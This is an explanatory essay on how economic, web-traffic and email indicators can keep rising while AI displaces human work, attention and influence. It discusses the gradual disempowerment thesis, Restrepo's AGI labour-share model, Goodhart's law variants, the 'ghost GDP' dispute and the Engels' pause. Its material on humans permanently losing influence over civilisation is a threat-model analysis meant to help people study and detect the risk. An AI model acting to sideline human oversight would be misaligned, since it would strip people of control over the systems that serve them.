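# When economic, engagement and oversight indicators stay healthy while people are bypassed

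## Indicators that depend on human participation

An indicator, or metric, is a number people use to judge how a system is doing, such as gross domestic product for an economy, monthly visits for a website, or the approval rate for a process in which people check a machine's work. Many indicators carry information about people only because people had to do the activity being counted. When AI takes over that activity, the number can hold steady or rise while human income, attention, skill or influence falls.

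In October 2025, for example, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, reported that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% compared with the same months of 2024. It attributed the fall to generative AI and AI search summaries. Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25* reports more than 88 billion views from web crawlers, AI bots and other nonhuman visitors in 2025, compared with a ten-year average of about 185 billion human views a year. *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, by Foundation staff members Petrillo and Müller, puts bots' share of page views at 35% and reports that bandwidth use had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots.

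With bots at that share, growth of about a fifth in bot views over a year would offset an 8% drop in human views. Bandwidth is an imperfect measure of visits because crawlers download many large multimedia files, but growth on that scale suggests that bot views probably grew by more than that. Anyone who watched only the total would then see a busier site even though fewer people were reading it.

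The difference between readers and crawlers matters to Wikipedia because some readers go on to edit articles or give money, while a crawler that copies an article to train a language model does neither. Total visits were always a proxy for readers, meaning a measure used in place of what people care about because the two usually move together. The proxy worked well as long as every visit needed a reader. That condition was close to true for years, so nobody had to write it into the definition of a page view. The unstated condition that each counted event required a person to work, attend or judge can be called the participation assumption.

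People can contribute to an indicator in three ways. They can do the work it counts, as volunteers did when they wrote the articles that raised Wikipedia's article count. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, now has the second-most articles. It has about six million articles but relatively few active users, and Lsjbot, a program built by the linguist Sverker Johansson, has been adding to it automatically. People can also be the audience that an indicator counts, as with page views, or supply a judgement, as reviewers do when they accept or reject a machine's output and so produce an approval rate. Judgement is already partly automated on Wikipedia too. Approved bots made nearly 40% of edits in 2024, and their tasks include countering vandalism, which requires deciding what counts as vandalism.

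One indicator can depend on people in several of these roles, and software may replace them in one role but not another. A song's play count once implied a human musician and a human listener. If software writes the song and people still listen, the count is still a fair measure of attention but no longer reflects musicians' work.

### The argument about gradual disempowerment

A miscounted website is a small problem, but a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues gives a reason to care about the participation assumption more widely. It introduced the idea of gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden takeover. The machine-learning conference ICML accepted a version of it that year as a position paper.

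The argument gives two reasons why large social systems serve human beings as well as they do. One is explicit control, which people exercise by voting and choosing what to buy. The other is that economies, states and cultures have needed human labour and thought to function, and this need has kept them roughly in line with human interests even where nobody was deliberately directing them. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, told the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours in an August 2025 interview, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He argues that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because freedom, private property and self-determination were the most effective way to achieve growth. He makes a similar case about culture, saying that groups with bad enough norms used to lose out to their neighbours.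 His extreme example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that, as he describes it, believed in no violence and no sex.

If machines become the more competitive choice in labour, decision-making, art and even companionship, the need for people disappears, along with the support that need provided. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, competition is enough to cause this, even if the machines do not seek power. Anyone who resists the pressure to automate loses ground to someone who does not. Duvenaud imagines a society where everyone is fond of human beings and would like to keep them in charge, but where putting a human surgeon in charge of an operation still looks irresponsible because a machine would do it more safely.

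Duvenaud accepts the principle behind the economist's objection that there is always more useful work to do, and that comparative advantage leaves people employable at some wage. But he replies that hiring people has its own costs, which can exceed the value of what they produce. Firms don't want to employ twelve-year-olds, for example, even at a dollar an hour. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, added that a person in a process built around much faster machines might slow it down and introduce errors, making their contribution negative at any wage.

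Explicit control, such as consumer choice and voting, also weakens when human participation is needed less, because it depends on that participation. Consumer choice is limited by income, which most people get from work. Voting depends on the state having some reason to heed voters, and the paper argues that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to do so.

For indicators, the awkward thing is that the same fact does both jobs. The need for human participation kept institutions tolerably aligned with people, and it also made the institutions' statistics informative about people. A firm that had to hire in order to grow had to pay wages, so its growth was decent evidence that somebody was earning. Take the need away and the protection weakens at the moment when the evidence does. The fault is therefore unlikely to announce itself in the usual figures, and Kulveit and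 colleagues remark that an economy in this condition could look as if it were thriving by traditional metrics. (They also propose some indicators meant to track human influence directly.)

They distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than today, but lose influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs.

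### Welfare and influence

Someone may consult an indicator to learn about people's welfare, meaning how well they live, or their influence, meaning how much their wishes affect what happens. Welfare and influence have moved together often enough that people have treated a single set of statistics as a measure of both, but the two diverge in cases of relative disempowerment.

Duvenaud describes a future in which almost every good and service costs less and people enjoy what he calls luxury apartments, while a machine economy grows around them to perhaps hundreds or thousands of times the size of the present one. People may still own this economy on paper, but they do not produce its output or decide its course. He compares them to kings who became figureheads, living comfortably but with very little freedom to act.

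Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and households receive 60 of them. Automation then expands output to 2,000 units, and households receive 120. Measured household consumption has doubled, and people really do have twice as much. But the share of output that goes to households has dropped from 60% to 6%, so firms have much less reason to consider what households want when deciding what to build. A welfare indicator would correctly register an improvement, but it would be a mistake to treat that improvement as evidence about households' influence over production.

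Studies of individual users in the style of *Who's in charge* also draw this distinction. At a larger scale, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states it most directly, allowing that humans might remain numerous and materially prosperous while permanently losing meaningful influence over civilisation's direction.

Its shorthand for human agency is a scale from 0, for no meaningful agency, to 1, for strong and effective influence. The scale is still only a concept. To measure agency with it, someone would have to decide which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Even then, a single value would not show how influence is spread among people or which decisions they can still contest.

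According to the same analysis, formal authority could persist after effective influence has gone, so records of people holding offices or signing documents are weak evidence that they still have influence. Under that analysis, disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost influence and will continue to lack any realistic way to regain it. A low reading on an indicator describes the present state, so whether people could recover has to be assessed separately.

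Even when people really do participate, their participation may not mean they have influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks at how individuals lose power in their everyday use of AI, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI agents. If such teams win because they are more efficient, but their output systematically departs from the values that people working alone would express, economically and culturally important work will drift away from human values even with a person present at every step.

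Not everyone agrees that influence is worth tracking for its own sake. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, argues that handing decisions to AI could be a very good outcome if the AI is aligned, so that it reliably pursues what people want. The notes describe humans as selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and argue that decisions should be judged by whether they are good for people or are what people would have wanted. On that view, a sound welfare indicator covers most of what one needs. Duvenaud would answer that welfare without influence is fragile, because people who are no longer needed depend on others continuing to respect their property and their claims. He concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how they would lose their share.

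### Whether people would notice and respond

Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to be difficult because pressure on one system spreads to the others. People might try to use the state and public opinion to protect their economic position. But companies that profit from replacing workers also have more money to influence policy and opinion, and each success brings them more money. AI could also give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for citizens to organise.

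Seeing the problem clearly might not solve it either. Duvenaud points to companies that grow more bureaucratic with age even though everyone involved can see it happening, and to clickbait, which both its makers and its viewers regret. He sees well-aligned AI advisers as the biggest reason for hope, since they could warn people and help them coordinate. But he doubts whether governments would let citizens have advisers capable of organising an effective protest against them, so ordinary people might get restricted versions.

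In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that this view is much too passive because the gradual scenarios include only feedback loops that reinforce the danger. They leave out the negative feedback that people supply when they interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. The Luddites broke machines in 1811–1812, and the Swing rioters attacked threshing machines in 1830–1834. More recently, the Writers Guild of America contested the use of AI through collective bargaining and a strike. The workers now under threat are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. People also act without waiting for accurate statistics, so in Jedlička's account, whom the public holds responsible for a round of lay-offs matters more than whether AI actually caused it.

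This is a good objection to any story in which people become poor without resisting, though Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. It is weaker against relative disempowerment. The historical protesters had lost wages or feared losing them, and it is harder to see why people would protest when their incomes are rising but they are losing influence.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points to a different weakness in these indicators. Human labour may lose its value, but humans will still own capital, and if AIs earn no wages, all income will go to human owners. The likely result is extreme concentration of power among a few people. The paper puts the chance that everyone loses power despite solved alignment at about a tenth of the chance of such concentration or of a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Duvenaud's own examples fit the concentration scenario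 fairly well. The English aristocracy had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution but still mostly missed the new wealth, and in 2025 an average saver had no direct way to invest in private AI companies such as Anthropic. If concentration is the main danger, aggregate indicators give poor warning even when they count only humans, because the human share of income could stay at 100% while most humans received almost none of it.

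The same notes suggest leaving much of the work until later, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. That is reasonable if the signs appear early, but in Duvenaud's sequence they might not. Living standards improve first, possibly for a long time, and fall only when land, energy or another basic resource becomes scarce and people have to compete with machines for it. A government that relied on welfare indicators would see no bad reading until its citizens had lost most of their bargaining power.

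## How a measure stops tracking people when machines do the counted work

Whether an indicator gives any warning that people are being bypassed depends on how its human and machine parts move together, which a model with two equations can show. In the model, the indicator, M, is the sum of human activity, h, and machine activity, a: M = h + a. People's welfare, W, depends only on human activity: W = k·h, where k is the value to people of each unit of that activity, such as the wage for an hour of work.

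Suppose people account for all 100 units at the start. Some years later, people account for 60 and machines for another 60. M has risen 20%, from 100 to 120, while W has fallen 40%, from 100k to 60k. The count is accurate in both years, so an auditor would find no error in it.

To see when this happens in general, let machines replace people at a rate s, so that each unit of human activity that disappears brings s units of machine activity. In symbols, a = c − s·h, where c is the amount of machine activity there would be if people did nothing. In the example machines added 60 units while people gave up 40, so s is 1.5. Substituting for a gives M = c + (1 − s)·h. Since c is constant, a change of one unit in h changes M by 1 − s and W by k. The covariance of two quantities is positive when they tend to rise and fall together, and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. Here it is

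Cov(M, W) = k(1 − s)Var(h),

where Var(h), the variance of h, measures how much human activity varies. With the same fall in human activity, from 100 units to 60, different replacement rates give these results:

| Replacement rate s | Machine part afterwards | Indicator M afterwards | Change in M | Change in W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | −40% | −40% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 80 | −20% | −40% |
| 1 | 40 | 100 | none | −40% |
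| 1.5 | 60 | 120 | +20% | −40% |

When the rate is between 0 and 1, the indicator moves in the right direction but by too little. At exactly 1 it stays still whatever happens to people, and above 1 it moves the wrong way. In practice the indicator can mislead at rates somewhat below 1, because real figures are noisy. At a rate of 0.9, a loss of 40 units of human activity shows up as a drop of 4, which an analyst could easily mistake for a seasonal change.

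Rates above 1 are quite plausible, because machines often take over a task by doing it more cheaply, and people tend to buy more of what gets cheaper. The rate can also be negative. A new tool may at first draw more people into an activity, so that h and a rise together. The indicator then exaggerates people's gains. Anyone who checks it against people's welfare at that stage will find an unusually strong relationship, and may trust the indicator more just before it starts to fail.

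The model's most doubtful assumption is that machine activity is worth nothing to people. If each machine unit is worth b to them, then W = k·h + b·a. In the example, people break even when b is two-thirds of k, and above that, W rises with the indicator. The size of b depends on what W stands for. If W stands for welfare, b could be close to k, since a consumer may value a machine-made product as much as a handmade one. If W stands for people's influence over production, b may be close to zero, because the machine's output does not depend on their cooperation.

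The model also holds k fixed, although AI may raise what an hour of human work earns. It treats the human and machine parts as separable, which is hard to defend when one programmer directs several AI agents. And h is a total, so it can stay level while most people lose their share to a few.

### Goodhart's law and related failures

Economists and social scientists have names for several ways that measures fail. The best known is Goodhart's law, usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart recalls coining it as a throwaway line at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. Statistical relationships that central banks relied on were breaking down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the monetary measures the banks had chosen as targets. His version was that a regularity in the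 data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- **Regressional:** the metric equals the goal plus noise, so anyone who picks the highest scores also picks lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players on height alone.
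- **Extremal:** picking extreme values leads into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. Wind speed rises with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer.
- **Causal:** someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between metric and goal. A teacher who alters grades produces no learning.
- **Adversarial:** other people respond to the metric with goals of their own. In the story of colonial India that gave the "cobra effect" its name, the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

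The equation M = h + a has the same form as what Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause, where the metric depends on both the goal and something the observer left out. They add that if the missing cause behaves nonlinearly, the result is a change of regime, a kind of extremal failure. Machine activity that stays near zero for decades and then grows quickly fits that description well.

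Automation closely resembles extremal Goodhart but doesn't strictly fit it, because they define a Goodhart effect as one that optimisation causes. In their extremal case, the observer enters the new regime by selecting higher and higher values of the metric. Automation can change the regime while the observer does nothing. The firms involved are optimising for something other than the metric. A firm that automates its accounts department is trying to cut costs rather than raise GDP, and a company that sends out a web crawler wants text and doesn't care about the website's visitor count.

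Gaming can still make things worse. Once somebody's pay depends on M, adding machine activity is an easy way to raise it. Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the cobra effect covers this kind of gaming, in which a person finds and changes a cause of the metric that was constant or unobserved when the regulator chose the metric.

A reversal of sign also appears in the mathematics of Goodhart's law. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study a metric that equals the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, they find only a weak effect. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge discrepancies are relatively common, the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the top values of the metric. In M = h + a with s above 1, the correlation is negative over the whole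 range, not only among the top values, because the discrepancy grows as the human part shrinks. This dependence matters here, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises the law without assuming independence.

Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, is that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. A school programme in Texarkana, for instance, paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on it. An indicator nobody acts on should therefore be fairly safe from corruption, but it can still stop tracking people when machines replace them, since h can fall and a can rise in a statistic that nobody has ever tied to a bonus or a budget.

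The Lucas critique is closer to the model because it involves no cheating. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, the economist Robert Lucas argues that statistical models of the economy are built from people's decision rules. People revise those rules when policy changes, so a relationship estimated under the old policy is a poor guide to the effects of a new one. For example, data may show a stable trade-off between inflation and output while average inflation is steady, but in Lucas's model, a government that then permanently raises inflation gets no extra output.

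In Lucas's argument, though, changes in policy cause the shifts. He sets technology aside, remarking in a footnote that a random walk probably describes shifts due to technological change well. A simple random walk is as likely to go up as down. But if machines keep getting cheaper relative to people, machines will mostly replace people rather than the reverse, and the errors in an indicator will build up instead of cancelling.

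### Email open rates after 2021

In a real case from email marketing, open rates suddenly began to include machine activity, though nobody was gaming them. Senders put a tiny image in each message and record an "open" when the recipient's device fetches the image from a server. Nieman Lab describes the open rate as important for selling newsletter advertising and for judging whether an email worked.

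On 7 June 2021 Apple (2021) announced Mail Privacy Protection, a feature to stop senders from learning when people open their messages. According to Apple's *Mail Privacy Protection & Privacy*, the feature downloads an email's images in the background whether or not the person engages with the email. Senders who count image downloads as opens can therefore record an open for a message nobody has looked at. Apple's stated aim was privacy, and the higher counts were a side effect.

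The change reached users on 20 September 2021. MediaPost's *Open And Shut* reports figures from Omnisend, an email marketing company, whose clients' average open rate rose from 13.6% in the first twenty days of that month to 22.1% in December. Earlier years had no such year-end rise. GDMA's *2023 International Email Benchmark* shows the worldwide open rate rising from 22% in 2021 to 31% in 2022, which the GDMA, an alliance of marketing associations, attributes to Apple's feature.

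The British figures are the most useful because they include clicks, which Apple's feature did not generate. In DMA's *Email Benchmarking Report 2023* (2023), the open rate rose from 19% in 2021 to almost 32% in 2022, while the share of emails in which somebody clicked a link stayed at 1.5%. Clicks as a share of opens fell from 9.9% to 4.4%. If people were opening emails in 2022 at the 2021 rate, about 13 of the 32 percentage points, or two-fifths of recorded opens, came from messages that nobody had opened. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since the 2021 average included the feature's first months. These figures are rough because the companies supplying the data vary from year to year and the volume of email was growing.

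In the model's terms, h stayed roughly constant while a jumped. The case is good evidence that an indicator can rise by two-thirds without any change in what people do and without anyone trying to raise it. It is not an example of machines displacing people, because that would also require h to fall, and readers went on reading.

Some senders had reason to leave the inflated open rate alone. Future B2B's *Newsletters After Apple Mail's Privacy Changes* (2024) observes that an open rate that includes Apple Mail users looks robust, compares well with other publishers' and makes the team feel good, and that the problems emerge only when someone checks other metrics. Senders may keep mailing people who lost interest long ago. In the DMA report, Guy Hanson of the email firm Validity warns that senders may greatly overestimate how engaged their audiences are, and that mailbox providers may then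 deliver fewer of their messages.

Later figures are still hard to interpret even when the cause is known. GDMA (2026) reports an open rate of 34.2% for 2025 and comments that consumers appear to be opening commercial emails more often again. This may be right, since click rates also recovered slightly that year, but the open rate cannot confirm it while automatic downloads are still counted as opens.

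### When the indicator falls and people are no worse off

Removing machine activity from a measure can make it undercount people. M+R (2022), a consultancy that works with non-profit organisations, describes email systems that report "human opens" separately from Apple's. Combined opens among the organisations it tracks rose by 17% between September and November 2021. Human opens fell, although just as many people were reading, because the systems could no longer distinguish an Apple user's real opens from automatic ones. A charity that followed the human figure would have thought it was losing supporters.

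Bonterra acknowledges in *FAQ Apple's Mail Privacy Program MPP Update* that its own filter has the same drawback and may leave out real opens by Apple Mail users. When Adobe's email tool stopped counting automatic opens in 2026, a customer, BrandonFa6 (2026), objected in *Significant Change in Email Opens* that people with Apple's privacy protection switched on also open emails themselves.

Counting clicks avoids this problem but misses most readers. Ter Meer, Kamyar and colleagues (2024), in *Engagement with health research summaries via digital communication*, studied a newsletter for participants in All of Us, a large American health study. They ended their comparison with other All of Us mailings at October 2021 because open rates became less reliable after that. Up to then, the newsletter's average open rate was 29.5%, but its average click rate was only 2%. Someone who learns what they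 wanted to know from a short health summary has no need to click.

An indicator can also fall because people are better off, even when every count is correct. Suppose human activity falls from 100 units to 60 and machines add only 20, so that M drops by 20%. If each machine unit is worth three times as much to people as a human one, W rises by 20%. A similar effect may explain part of the fall in Wikipedia's human page views. A reader who gets a correct answer from an AI summary doesn't need to visit Wikipedia and may be better off, even though Wikipedia has lost a potential editor. Free AI services, which GDP largely leaves out, could affect economic statistics in much the same way.

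Some counted activity was always a burden. The hours people spend filling in tax forms have a negative k, so a fall in those hours is good news. An analyst who treated every decline in human participation as disempowerment would raise many false alarms.

### Whether this is just ordinary proxy error

A statistician might reasonably object that all proxies are imperfect and none of this is new. The equation is elementary, and Manheim and Garrabrant had already described its form. Every inexact metric has regressional error, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) examines real-world failures of metrics and ways to limit the harm. The objection often holds in practice too. If the machine part is large but steady, it adds a constant to the indicator, which an analyst can subtract.

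The objection is weaker when machines replace people. Averaging over more data reduces ordinary noise in an indicator. But a replacement rate above 1 reverses the indicator's direction, so more data of the same kind makes an analyst more confident of the wrong answer. Historical checks don't help much either, because they come from a period when a was close to zero. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, say that the importance of society's reliance on human labour is hard to recognise because nobody has seen its absence. They note that labour's share of American GDP has stayed around 60% for more than a century. Anyone who tested GDP as a proxy for workers' pay during that time would have found it dependable, but the data could not have shown what happens when production stops needing workers.

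Checking several indicators against one another also helps less here, because it depends on their errors being unrelated. Analysts could detect inflated email open rates by comparing them with clicks, because Apple's software fetched images but did not follow links. An AI assistant that reads its owner's mail, follows the links and fills in the forms would raise opens, clicks and form submissions together, so the figures would appear to confirm one another.

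The remedies also differ. People who worry about Goodhart's law can reduce gaming by lowering the stakes attached to a metric or keeping it secret. Neither step would have fixed open rates, because senders needed to count human opens separately, and the privacy feature prevents that for Apple Mail users.

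## Whether output can grow while households fall behind

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period. Statisticians can add up what producers make, the incomes that people and firms earn by making it, or what buyers spend on it. Apart from measurement errors the three totals agree, because every dollar a buyer pays for a finished product becomes somebody's income or goes in tax. In symbols,

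output = wages + profits and rents + taxes on production = C + I + G + NX,

where C is household consumption, I is investment, G is government purchases and NX is exports minus imports.

The identity holds whoever gets the money. Suppose a firm sells services worth 100, pays 60 in wages and keeps 40 as profit. It then automates, pays 10 in wages and keeps 90. It adds 100 to GDP in both cases. If its former employees spend 50 less, total spending does not fall as long as the owners spend or invest 50 more, perhaps on data centres. Columbia Business School's *660 Billion Disconnect Between Corporate Accounting and GDP* warns that growth from household consumption differs from growth in which firms race to outspend each other on capital, though GDP adds the two together.

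So the accounts allow output to grow while wages fall. Whether this could continue for decades depends on how much production needs people.

### Restrepo's model

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, or compute. For each kind of work,

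work done = human work + compute ÷ α,

where α is the compute it takes to match one unit of human work. Until somebody works out how to automate a task, α is infinite and only people can do it. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every task, including physical and social ones, and that the stock of compute grows without limit.

He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing unless that work expands or its price rises without limit. His candidates include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else grows. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples.

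In the long run, machines take part in all the bottleneck work, and only supplementary work can remain exclusively human. A task that only people do cannot expand along with compute, so if it were a bottleneck, its price would rise until firms found it worthwhile to use machines for it. This holds even though the principle of comparative advantage suggests that people should specialise in whatever they are relatively best at.

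Output then becomes linear in compute and labour, so that each adds to the total separately. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck,

Y = A(Q + H),

where Y is output, Q is the stock of compute, H is the compute it would take to replicate everything people do, and A is the output from one more unit of compute. An hour of human work is now worth the compute it saves, so total wages are A·H. The labour share, the fraction of income from production that goes to workers, is H/(Q + H), which tends to zero as Q grows.

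In a simplified example with invented numbers, human work equals 100 units of compute, and each unit of compute produces one unit of output.

| Compute | Output | Total wages | Income of compute owners | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |

Output grows fiftyfold while total wages stay the same. In the notation of the earlier model, M = h + a, the human part h is constant and all the growth comes from the machine part a. Output growth therefore doesn't show whether wages are rising. Supplementary work doesn't change this much. People who do it may keep their jobs, but only while they earn less than it would cost firms to automate their work.

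Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, that the economy's present computing capacity is 10^21, and that its long-run capacity could reach 10^54. Even at 10^15 operations per second each, a lower bound he uses elsewhere, several billion people together have several thousand times the capacity of present computers. About a dozen doublings of compute would close that gap. The comparison is very rough, since matching a worker's output may take much more or much less compute than matching a brain.

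### Whether workers would be better or worse off

Restrepo finds that average wages can still exceed those before AGI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI, they would produce as much as people did before. If they were worth more there than in the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output. But a competitive economy already maximizes output, so their wages in the AGI economy must be at least as high as what they would produce in the zone. If people in the example produced 80 before AGI, total wages would rise from 80 to 100 and then stay there.

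The comparison is with an economy that has no compute, and the argument assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land or energy is also scarce, the people in the zone must compete with the AGI economy for it. Restrepo replies that the total of wages and returns to land would still rise, but someone who rents would not receive the returns to land.

In *Discussion*, a published comment on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are much less sure that workers would gain. Today's economy is already partly automated, and it is unclear whether moving from there to full automation would help workers. Wages have historically fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. The three economists also suggest that owners of AI companies might gain overwhelming political power and use it to change how income is distributed, so that workers no longer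 receive the value of what they produce.

They also question the assumption that doubling compute and labour doubles output. The supply of rare earth minerals could limit growth, and people spend more on things like healthcare and entertainment as they get richer. Some of these services may need a human to provide them. Spectators watch athletes partly because athletes are human, and it isn't obvious that any amount of compute could replace that.

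This last objection matters most for the labour share. If people spent a steady fraction of their growing incomes on things only humans could provide, wages would grow with output. In *We Wont Be Missed*, a set of slides on the same model, Restrepo answers that human performers would compete with AI entertainment, and that even a priceless art form would support growing wages for only a select few. That seems right for sport, where a few stars can serve a huge audience, but less convincing for care or teaching, if people keep wanting a human present.

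Thompson and colleagues' other main doubt is about timing. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, so compute may not keep growing as Restrepo assumes. But they also report that better algorithms from 2014 to 2023 improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. Slower improvement in chips would delay the fall in the labour share, perhaps for a long time, but would not stop it unless compute stopped growing.

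### The ghost GDP dispute

In February 2026, a much more dramatic version of the argument spread through financial markets. Citrini Research, an investment research firm, presents *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) as a scenario, not a prediction. It is a fictional memo dated June 2028, in which American unemployment has reached 10.2%, shares have fallen 38% from their peak, and the labour share has dropped from 56% to 46% in four years. GDP and productivity had boomed before the crash. Commentators in the story use the name "ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy".

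The crisis comes from a feedback loop. AI improves, companies lay off workers, and those workers spend less. Companies with weaker sales then buy more AI to protect their margins, which leads to more lay-offs. Citrini Research says this loop has "no natural brake".

The market-making firm Citadel Securities replied within days in *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). It argues from the GDP identity that if measured output rises, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too. Profits don't vanish, because their owners spend or reinvest them and governments tax them. The firm expects adoption to follow an S-curve, starting slowly and levelling off, and cites survey data showing that daily use of AI at work was fairly stable. It also argues that rapid automation would drive up the price of compute until people were cheaper for some tasks.

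The accounting objection defeats the literal claim about ghost GDP. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) makes the same point in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* and adds that the scenario's spending on data centres is itself demand. In one of Citrini Research's own examples, a company cuts its spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Of the $30 million that employees lose, $15 million goes to AI suppliers and the rest goes to the company's owners or to customers through lower prices.

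A weaker definition of ghost GDP, from *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026), still holds up. It is the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of labour income, which can be positive without anything disappearing. For small changes, it equals the rate at which the labour share is falling, which economists already measure. Citadel Securities accepts that the labour share could collapse if firms could replace nearly all workers at a stable cost.

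Its points about adoption and compute are less reassuring about the long run. Stable daily use in early 2026 is evidence against an imminent crisis, but it doesn't show where adoption will level off. The cost of compute protects wages only while compute stays expensive relative to human work. Restrepo's model includes this protection, which keeps wages above zero, but the labour share still tends to zero.

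### Whether demand could collapse

The identity does not rule out a recession, because spending and output can fall together. The economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, works out when this might happen. In his example, output starts at 100, and workers receive 60% of income. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend only 20 cents. Automation then cuts workers' share of income to 5%. Lower prices encourage people to buy somewhat more, but not enough to make up for the spending lost as income shifts to owners, and output falls to about 52.

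That version of the model leaves out investment. If owners' savings paid for new factories or data centres, spending could hold up. In a version with investment, Imas finds that investment would have to rise from 15% of output to over 50% to keep output at 100. Lower interest rates would normally encourage some of this investment, but central banks can cut them only so far. Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest employment subsidies and cuts in labour taxes to complement monetary policy.

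Imas still thinks the economy is unlikely to shrink. For it to shrink, the labour share would have to fall very far, rich people would have to run out of things to buy or invest in, and governments would have to do nothing in response. In the static example, output would stay at 100 if cheaper goods led households to roughly double their baseline consumption, the part that does not depend on income. He thinks weak demand is more likely to slow AI-driven growth than to reverse it.

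Companies may keep replacing workers even if they can see the danger. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms whose workers are also their industry's customers. In its illustrative example, replacing a worker saves a firm 70 cents for each dollar of wages but costs the industry 35 cents in sales. If ten firms share that loss equally, the firm that automates bears only 3.5 cents of it. Each firm therefore automates more than would be best for all of them together, and twice as much when there are very many firms. In the baseline model, owners spend nothing on the industry's products, and output stays fixed while prices fall. The paper makes a good case that competition can cause too much automation, but it does not show that a whole economy would shrink.

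A collapse in demand is easier to detect from GDP, because GDP would eventually fall. Even in Citrini Research's scenario, real GDP is shrinking by the second quarter of 2027. The warning might come late, since well-paid workers in the scenario keep spending from their savings for two or three quarters. Chen adds that hiring freezes would probably come first and be hard to see, because firms don't issue redundancy notices for jobs they never create. But if owners spend and invest enough to replace workers' lost spending, output can keep growing indefinitely, and GDP may never give a warning.

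### The Engels' pause

Britain may have gone through something like this during the Industrial Revolution. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) names the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in the 1840s. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, but wages adjusted for the cost of living rose by only 12%. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half in the middle of the nineteenth, while the profit share more than doubled from 20%.

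From 1840 to 1900, by contrast, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen argues that profits helped end the pause. New technology had increased the demand for capital, and owners saved and invested much of their profits. Once the stock of capital met this demand, wages grew along with productivity.

Other historians dispute these figures. Gregory Clark estimates that wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen thinks, though Allen finds Clark's series unconvincing. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that output per worker grew faster than what wages could buy, but finds that labour's share changed little. Both can be true because workers don't buy the same things they make. If cloth gets cheaper and bread does not, a weaver's pay can keep up with productivity when measured in cloth and fall behind when measured in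 bread. Crafts concludes that the Industrial Revolution is not a case where labour-saving technology badly damaged labour's share.

The pause is therefore doubtful evidence that machines took income from workers, but it is better evidence that indicators can mislead. On either Allen's or Crafts's account, a person who judged workers' living standards by output per worker would have been too optimistic for about sixty years. Output and wages may have diverged again more recently, without AGI. *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) finds that average real wages in Britain and America were flat after 1970 while output per worker grew.

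The comparison is less reassuring about how an AI-driven pause would end. In Allen's explanation, investment eventually raised wages because the new machines needed people to work them. In Restrepo's long run the machines don't need people, so wages in the example stay at 100 even when investment raises compute from 900 units to 9,900.

### Who owns the capital

Households can own capital, so a falling labour share does not by itself mean that they are falling behind. If every household in the example owned an equal stake in the compute, each would receive an equal share of nearly all the income, and the 1% labour share would not lower anyone's living standards.

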